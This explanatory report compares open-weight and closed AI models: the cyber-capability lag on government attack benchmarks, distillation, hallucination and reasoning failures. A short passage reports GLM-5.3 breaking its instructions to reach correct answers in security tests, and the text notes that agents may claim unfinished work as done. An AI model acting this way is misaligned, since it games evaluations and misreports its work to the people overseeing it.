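Governments have studied the lag most closely in cybersecurity, where it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can download models with today's best abilities but without the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

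The range comes from two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4-Pro. In the second, the models attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

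AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. AISI didn't tune its setup to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The closed models that the open ones matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Open models may not catch up as quickly with these two or later closed models.

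In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. In attempts on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any code they like on the target. The leading models achieved it on 20 of the flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, so these figures compare underlying ability, not what an ordinary customer could get from each service.

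On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two publicly released closed models completed it in six and seven. K3 can therefore attack a small, weakly defended network by itself, but is far from doing so reliably. Ten attempts give only a loose estimate of K3's success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45%.

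An attacker can partly make up for a model's low reliability by retrying. If the true success rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, ten tries would give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert, so retries were safe. On a real network, a failed attempt could alert the defenders and end the attack.

GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, narrowed the gap again. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model. GLM-5.3 trailed on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. In Z.ai's timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 finished 181. Mythos 5 gained more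 from four extra hours, which raised its total by 36% to 247, while GLM-5.3's rose by 24% to 130.

Z.ai's score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai's setup may have differed. Outside tests also found that GLM-5.3 has strong cyber capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model in its September assessment. Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

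Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, which suggests that open models trail closed ones by under five months in building attacks. Epoch's estimate from October is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, was at a level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is better at building attacks than at other cyber tasks.

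GLM-5.3 has also succeeded against real software. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. This is stronger evidence of practical ability than a benchmark score, because Firefox was not built as a test.

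Scores can also overstate what a model did. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate tests. An evaluator who checks only the final answer would count a correct answer as a success even if the model broke its instructions to get it.

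### What the same work costs

Open models are usually cheaper. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Both of those did better than GLM-5.2 on most of CAISI's tests, so a fairer comparison is with an older closed model of similar ability. AISI made that comparison using the developers' advertised prices:

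| Open model and closed match | Attempt on a simulated network (100 million tokens) | Narrow task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 against $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

The price gap between models differs per token and per task, partly because models need different amounts of text to solve the same problem. V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper per token and 45 times cheaper per finished task.

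The right-hand column includes only tasks that both models solved every time, so it excludes tasks on which the open model was unreliable. On those tasks, the saving depends on how often the open model fails and whether its failures can be detected. Suppose Opus 4.6 always solves a task for $15.17 and each attempt by GLM-5.2 costs $6.12. If software can recognise a correct result and the attempts are independent, retrying GLM-5.2 until it succeeds is cheaper on average as long as more than 40% of its attempts succeed. For V4-Pro against Opus 4.5, the break-even success rate is about 2%. If a person has to review each attempt, a few minutes of their time can cost more than the model and quickly erase the saving.

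The best open models are not always so cheap. In September, Mozilla found that the leading open model scored three points below the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much.

### How much do open models owe to distillation?

Open developers may have kept the lag short partly by learning from closed models. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which can include worked solutions, code and records of an agent using tools. This gives the developer examples of behaviour that the stronger model's makers spent heavily to produce.

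The US government has accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the company had built an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models". Kratsios called covert distillation on an industrial scale an attempt to steal American technology. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option.

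Others doubt that distillation explains much of the result. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that it couldn't explain away Kimi K3's performance. His view is more persuasive because OpenAI would have an interest in blaming distillation. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated and expects it to matter less as training methods change. Uren agrees with Ball and Lambert.

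The two sides are partly answering different questions. Moonshot could have copied a great many answers and still have produced most of K3's ability through its own work, such as generating reinforcement learning tasks on a large scale. Measuring how much the copied answers contributed would require training the model again without them and comparing the results, which outsiders can't do with the weights alone.

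If closed developers managed to block distillation, open developers who depend on it heavily would fall further behind. Those who mostly use it to save time and money on the later stages of training could replace it with their own data at a higher cost. Release dates offer a small clue about how much developers depend on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 only 64 days after that model came out, which was probably enough time to train an existing model on Fable 5.1's answers, but not to build a model of that size from scratch. Moonshot must already have had a strong model, though it could have distilled earlier closed models to make it.

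## Why do models state false things with confidence?

Catching up with closed models would not stop open models from stating falsehoods, because the leading closed models do it too. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. There are three main kinds:

- **A false fact from memory.** Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.
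- **A claim that the supplied document doesn't support.** A summary might say that a drug trial had 400 patients when the report gives no number. The claim could even be true, but the reader can't rely on the document for it.
- **An invented or misused citation.** The source doesn't exist, or it exists but doesn't support the claim. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research that cited invented cases. The lawyers had believed the cases were real.

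A model can make a faulty inference, agree with a mistaken user or, when working as an agent, say it has finished work that it hasn't. These errors can look similar, but they have partly different causes.

### Why rare facts produce errors

During pretraining, models learn facts well if they follow a pattern or appear on many pages, so models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is harder to learn, because nothing else in the data predicts it. The model learns that a date should follow "was born on" but not which date, so it spreads its probability over many dates, and the software picks one.

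Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts like these, even if the training data contains no mistakes. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the statements it considers 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Suppose that there are a billion examples about birthdays, that 20% of them give a birthday found nowhere else, and that *δ* is zero. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the model will get at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

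Facts that appear only once in the data matter because a method from Alan Turing uses them to estimate how much the data left out. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of any further examples will be new.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general bound, based on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are false ones picked at random. An examiner uses the model as a judge, accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*F*, where *F* is the number of plausible false statements. If *T* is the number of true ones, then

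error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − *T*/*F* − *δ*

The proof has three steps:

1. The judge can accept a false statement. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/*F*, so if the judge accepts 10% of all false statements, the model will produce them more than 10% of the time.
2. The judge can also reject a true statement. A calibrated model produces rejected statements about as often as they occur in the training data. True ones can make up at most *T*/*F* of its output, because each has a probability of 1/*F* or less, so the rest must be false.
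3. Adding the two gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

If the judge is wrong on 10% of the test and the two correction terms are small, the model will state falsehoods at least 20% of the time. For obscure birthdays the judge can do little better than guess at random, which implies that almost every date the model gives will be wrong. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small because it adjusts the model to improve its predictions. If the model gave the accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would improve them.

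Some hallucinations have other causes. Models can repeat errors in their training data. They also receive text as tokens instead of letters, which makes letters hard to count. Over ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", even though the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

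### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer or say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and SWE-bench, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that doesn't know the answer can only earn a point by guessing, so a developer who wants a high score is better off with a model that always guesses.

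A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability *p* averages *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points when it answers. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the average is 4*p* − 3, so answering scores better than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

| Confidence | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
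|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 75% | +0.75 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |

To set the threshold at *t*, the examiner makes the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*). (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula yields 3.) Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions. They think adding more specialised hallucination tests would achieve little while most other tests still reward guessing.

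Some evaluators have moved in this direction. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives factual accuracy a weight of 10% in its main index and avoidance of hallucination a separate 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It also runs a test of legal work in which a document scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

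### How much does this explain?

The bounds apply to pretrained models, so, as Kalai and colleagues note, they don't prove that a finished assistant has to hallucinate. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no factual errors but be much less useful than a language model.

The argument about grading is harder to assess because it shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers pursuing those scores. Training the same model under two grading schemes and comparing the results would test this directly. Developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their models behave very differently. On one set of difficult questions, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 1.4% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45.1% of the time,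 so developers' own training choices must matter too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced the paper, reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5, so developers can evidently make progress before the benchmarks change.

Instructions alone don't solve the problem either. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told models to answer only if confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong. Most models still gave more wrong answers than right ones. This fits the idea that training has taught models to guess, and suggests that stating a confidence threshold will have little effect until developers train models to follow it.

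The scheme also treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one with ten, and it does not account for useful partial answers such as "sometime in autumn".

### Knowing more and guessing less

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis runs, measures knowledge and abstention separately. Its questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and models answer without search or other tools. The original version had 6,000 questions. The current one, v1.1, has 3,000 and leaves out those that had become too easy. It has three scores:

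- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns.
- The hallucination rate is the share of misses that are wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or abstentions.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The table gives comparable figures for earlier closed models. Some are approximate because they were calculated from the published scores.

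| Model | Questions and date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | Original, November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | Original, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |

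Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, even though its hallucination rate is higher. Most of the improvement comes from greater knowledge. When Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, although it makes no more mistakes than before. A model that abstained from everything would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September show something close to this, as MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny open model, had the lowest hallucination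 rate, at 1%.

Large models can learn to abstain too. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have a rate of 4% on v1.1, the lowest of any model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from late 2025, had a rate of 88% on the original questions. The change of questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so Google has probably trained its newer models to abstain. Neither Gemini 4 model is among the three most accurate, which are all versions of Fable 5.2 with different amounts of reasoning.

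The scoring rule also affects the ranking in Google's FACTS tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested closed models on 2,104 short questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right and GPT-5 got 55.7%, so o3 ranks higher on accuracy, the test's main measure. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so o3 got about 41% wrong and GPT-5 about 31%. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right would put GPT-5 ahead, about 25 to 16.

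Both sets of questions are hard on purpose, so these figures overstate how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

### Do open models hallucinate more?

The best closed models recall more facts than the best open ones, judging by the top of the accuracy ranking. Much of this gap is probably due to size and training. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that larger open models tend to recall more facts than smaller ones but are not always more reliable. A model small enough to run on a laptop will lack many facts, whether or not its developer publishes the weights.

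Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they abstain. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested two small open models that each correctly described 38.8% of the people and things in its questions. Gemma-2-9B hallucinated on 59% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on only 30%, because Llama abstained far more often. Some models abstained too much to be useful. The open gpt-oss-20b declined to answer 56% of the questions, and the closed GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

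*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, found that most of the open models and two of the three leading commercial models it tested nearly always guessed when they couldn't answer a question correctly. The six Jais 3 models usually abstained, in both Arabic and English and at every size. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that even small models can learn to abstain.

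Differences in knowledge therefore explain the gap between open and closed models better than differences in abstention do. Publishing the weights causes neither difference. The evidence is still thin, because these tests don't compare open and closed models of the same size and age. FACTS can't settle the matter, because its memory test includes only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly. Open models would look worse on those questions even if they knew as much as closed ones.

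### What search and documents fix

Search gives a model facts that its training data mentioned rarely or not at all. In the FACTS search test, every model used the same search engine to answer 1,884 questions, many of which required combining several facts. Each share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the shares of right answers and abstentions.

| Closed model | Wrong from memory | Declined from memory | Wrong with search | Declined with search |
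|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| o3 | 41% | 2% | 18% | 7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% | 14% | 10% | 17% |

The memory and search questions are different, so the table doesn't measure exactly how much search helps. Even with search, the models still give wrong answers to roughly one in ten difficult questions or more. Claude 4.5 Opus did worst of the four from memory but gave the fewest wrong answers with search, partly because it declined more often. A memory test can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model for someone who always uses search.

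Search helps only if the model uses the right search terms. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and answer from irrelevant pages. If a search finds nothing useful, grading that marks answers only as right or wrong still rewards a guess.

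A model can have the right page and still misreport it. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, cites European Broadcasting Union tests in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. That figure covers misrepresentation in general, not just invented facts.

FACTS also tests whether models stick to a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The judges also fail vague answers, because a model could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69% even though it did better when answering from memory (76% against 63%), so a model that knows more isn't necessarily better at sticking to a text.

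These document scores are rough. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, graded the answers, and their grades matched those of human raters only 76% and 72% of the time in a check on 320 examples. Google also built the tests, on which its own models score highest. However, Cheng and colleagues found that a mixed panel of judges from three companies produced the same ranking on the memory questions.

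### Real citations, unsupported claims

A model with search can more easily avoid inventing citations, because it can link to a page it has retrieved. A reader can also catch an invented case or article by looking it up. Misused citations, where the source is real but doesn't support the claim, are harder to catch because the link works and the source may be about the right subject. To find the error, a reader has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

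A model can also omit a citation where one is most needed. A 2026 audit examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, had written for three research-level mathematics problems. It found no confirmed invented citations, but every proof relied on at least one essential claim that the model called a "fundamental result" or "standard argument" without justifying it. Checking the references would have missed all of these claims. An automatic check for unsupported premises raised five flags, all correct, but they covered only half of the proofs.

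Eight single attempts by an older model are weak evidence of how often current models state false things with confidence. Computer-checked proofs in Lean don't have this problem. In a legal brief or a medical summary, a person has to check where each important claim came from, including those the model presents as common knowledge.

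## Where does reasoning break down?

A model can have every fact it needs and still reach the wrong conclusion. Researchers repeatedly find that models change their answers when someone rewords a question or adds detail, overlook information in long inputs, do worse when a user reveals a task in stages, and misjudge physical space. Many of the best-known examples come from models that are years old, and some of these failures have largely disappeared.

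### Two reviews of the research

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from logic, relevance or fact. They sort failures by the kind of reasoning a task needs. Informal reasoning covers everyday judgment, such as working out what another person believes, while formal reasoning covers logic, mathematics and code. Embodied reasoning concerns the physical world. They also separate three types of failure:

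| Type of failure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | The model's design or training causes it, and it affects many kinds of task | A model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A" |
| Application-specific | It affects one area of use | A model's plan for a robot includes physically impossible actions |
| Robustness | The model does well until someone makes a trivial change | Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changes the answer |

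A weakness can belong to more than one type. When a language model processes a token, it can draw only on that token and those before it, so the order of information in a prompt can affect the result even when it makes no logical difference. Song and colleagues class this order bias as fundamental because it comes partly from the model's design, but users notice it as a lack of robustness.

The review counts o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, among the state-of-the-art models. Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, took the review as evidence that even the latest systems have major problems with reasoning. The review can't show that, because it catalogues failures without measuring how often current models still fail in those ways. Song told Live Science that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". That could be true even if most of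 these failures disappear, since developers also change how they train models and which tools they provide.

In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed which limitations researchers study. They started with almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to find the 14,648 that discussed limitations in depth. The model's ratings agreed with human experts' ratings about as well as the experts agreed with each other. By early 2025, more than 30% of papers on language models dealt with the models' limitations.

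Among papers on limitations at the main language-technology conferences, reasoning was the most common topic, with a share of 26% or 36% depending on the grouping method. Between 2022 and 2024, the share on long inputs at these conferences rose from about 2% to 10% by one method, but the other found no rise. Among preprints, the share on combining text with images and other media rose from about 2% to nearly 10%, while the share on sensitivity to prompts fell from 10% in 2023 to about 5% in 2025. These figures measure researchers' attention, so the fall in work on prompt sensitivity could mean that models had improved or that researchers had turned to other topics.

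### Rewording and extra detail

Every token in a prompt can influence a model's prediction. During training, models learn patterns that usually accompany the right answer, and some of these are incidental, such as a familiar phrase or the position of the correct option. If the phrase changes, the model's answer may change too. Irrelevant details can also take weight from relevant ones in attention, the part of the calculation that sets how much each earlier token counts. Researchers test whether incidental details affect the answer by changing names in a maths problem or renaming variables in a program, which doesn't change the correct solution.

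Even relevant, correct detail can harm a model's performance. In *FindStatBench*, Dan (2026) asked models to write a short Python program for each of 2,329 mathematical rules. The models had one attempt and could not run their code. One rule concerns partitions, which are ways of writing a whole number as a sum, such as 5 = 4 + 1. If each number is drawn as a row of dots, the rule counts the dots in each column, which turns 4 + 1 into 2 + 1 + 1 + 1.

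Given no examples, the open model Qwen3-235B wrote a perfect program for this rule. When Dan added five correct examples to the prompt, the model's program gave the right result for only one of 1,739 hidden test cases and failed on all five examples. On two other rules, adding examples reduced accuracy from 100% to 1% and 13%. Dan suggests that the examples drew the model away from a standard method it had already learned.

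These three rules are extreme cases, and a user could have caught the errors by running each program on the examples. Dan tried a version of this check on the whole benchmark, sending the model the examples its programs had failed. The share of tasks solved rose from 38% to 43%. The model improved on 385 tasks but did worse on 274, so a second attempt also needs checking.

Qwen3-235B dates from 2025, but rewording a question still caused problems for newer models in the Princeton team's reliability tests, which covered closed models released up to mid-2026. Anyone relying on an important answer can ask the question in two or three ways and see whether the answer changes.

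### Information lost in long inputs

Researchers have found that models tend to give the beginning and end of a long input more weight than the middle. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) cites an experiment in which models had to find facts in a set of documents. Their performance fell by up to 30% when the relevant information was in the middle third of the input instead of the first or last third. A model with this weakness might miss an exception on page 40 of an 80-page contract.

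Earlier information can also interfere with later updates, and Song and colleagues report that this affects models much more than people. If a file gives a price and then revises it twice, a model may report one of the old prices.

The 30% figure comes from 2023, and developers have since trained models to handle much longer inputs, so it doesn't measure how much current models miss. Newer results from FindStatBench at first seem to show a sharp drop in accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden test cases by prompt length.

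| Model | Kind | Under 2,000 characters | 2,000 to 4,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 69% | 50% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 54% | 30% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 68% | 49% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 59% | 42% | 10% |

Dan concludes that long mathematical prompts disrupt every system, but much of the drop could be because rules that take longer to describe are probably also more complicated. 4,000 characters is only a page or two, and Google's FACTS test showed that models can handle much longer documents. The last column also contains only 23 tasks.

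A better test would keep the question the same and change only the position of the relevant fact or the amount of text around it. Someone who wants a model to review long contracts can test it on a few of their own by moving one clause to the beginning, middle and end and asking the same question each time.

### Tasks revealed in stages

People often start a conversation with a vague request and add requirements as they think of them. Philippe Laban and colleagues imitated this by splitting complete tasks into pieces and giving models one piece per turn. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that all 15 models Laban's team tested did substantially worse this way than when given the whole task at once. According to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, the average drop was 39%.

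Laban and colleagues attribute models' errors in multi-turn conversations mainly to answering too early. If someone asks what it will cost to paint a fence without giving its length, a model may assume 20 metres and calculate a price. That answer stays in the conversation, so when the user later says the fence is 35 metres long, the model may correct one number and leave others that were based on the old length.

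*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested this explanation by deleting the model's earlier replies from the conversation. Accuracy on maths problems partly recovered, and in many of the recovered cases the earlier replies had distracted or confused the model. The replies can't be the whole cause, though, because the recovery was only partial. *SeDT* (2026) suggests another cause: models give too little attention to requirements that arrive in the middle of a conversation, much as they do to the middle of a long document.

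*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. Adding a component that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions significantly reduced the loss in performance. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that misjudges what the user wants is also likely to answer too soon.

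Further training can recover most of the performance that models lose when tasks arrive in pieces. The models in *Found in Conversation* (2026) initially lost at least 31%, and training closed 75% to 100% of the gap. On database tasks, five models' scores rose from 25–40% to 51–82%. The smallest model got somewhat worse at tasks given all at once, but the others did not. The failure therefore seems to come largely from how developers train models, and less from a fixed limit of their design.

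These experiments show that the problem persisted in some models in May 2026, but not how badly it affects the newest closed models. Song and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have neglected such conversations. When a long conversation goes wrong, a user can start a new one with all the requirements in a single message, which also removes the model's earlier mistakes from the context.

### Physical space

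Text rarely spells out what people learn by handling objects, such as which way a bracket must face to hold a shelf. Images provide more of this information, but Song and colleagues report that models that accept them often rely on what is common in their training data instead of what is in the picture. These models also have difficulty tracking several objects at once. A wrongly assembled chair presents both problems because it looks much like a normal chair and has many similar parts.

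In early 2025, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues concluded in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* that spatial cognition had not yet emerged. Some of the simpler failures have since disappeared. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* benchmark, which asks about positions and directions on a grid, is now archived, and GPT-5.4 scores 99% on it. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* found models mostly reliable on core spatial tasks, but they still made mistakes about depth, left- and right-handed coordinates, and the conventions of 3D software.

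Spotting mistakes in furniture assembly is harder. Epoch AI's test used 60 photos from three furniture builds with deliberate mistakes, which the model has to find by comparing each photo with the instructions, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead. With 60 photos, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, far too small to explain the rise, but three builds are a narrow sample of furniture.

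An 80% score means the model misjudges about one photo in five. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is too slow to guide someone in real time. DoNews puts the model's median reasoning time at about three minutes, the shortest of any model in the test.

On another test, a model has matched people. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* asks each model to draw floor plans of 50 apartments, using about 20 photos of each. Software compares each plan with the real layout, including the number of rooms and how they connect. Random plans average 0, and a perfect plan would score 1. Gemini 4 Carbon and people both scored 0.586, which is not close to perfect. The comparison is slightly uneven because people attempted only some of the apartments, according to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*.

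Models have done much worse with video. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about videos of people assembling furniture, such as which connection was made first. People answered more than 94% correctly and the best models about 41%, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. The models included GPT-5, from 2025. Scores on the photo test rose quickly, so GPT-6 and Gemini 4 could do considerably better.

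Acting in space is harder still, because the model also has to control movement and recover from slips. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten simulated household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

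### When a model runs out of room

Some apparent reasoning failures are caused by the limit set on a model's output length. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and both count towards this limit. If the reasoning takes up too much of the limit, the user gets a blank or unfinished answer, which an evaluator may mark as wrong.

In FindStatBench, models often reached the token limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 1,600 tokens, 36% of responses from gpt-oss-120b and 46% from the smaller gpt-oss-20b were blank. Even at 4,000 tokens, 24% and 35% of responses reached the limit. The closed GPT-5.4-mini had the same problem and initially left 671 tasks without a working program. Dan reran these tasks with a limit of 6,400 tokens and lower reasoning effort.

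| Result of the second try | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completely correct program | 62 |
| Program with at least one error | 505 |
| Still no program | 104 |

The limit had therefore hidden some correct solutions, but GPT-5.4-mini failed most of these tasks even with a higher limit. That makes sense, because models tend to reason longest about the problems they find hardest. A blank answer is weak evidence either way about whether a model could have solved a task.

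The same issue complicates a well-known result from 2025, described by Song and colleagues, in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi became more complex. A critic objected that the design made the models look worse than they were, partly because some solutions were too long to write out. Moving a tower of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 32,767 moves for 15 disks. At five tokens per move, the list alone would take more than 160,000 tokens, more than most models could produce in one response at the time.

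Evaluators can reduce the problem by raising the token limit and reporting blank answers separately from wrong ones. After an audit in October 2026, Epoch AI began telling models how many tokens they had left in its *Chess Puzzles* benchmark.

### Do open and closed models fail differently?

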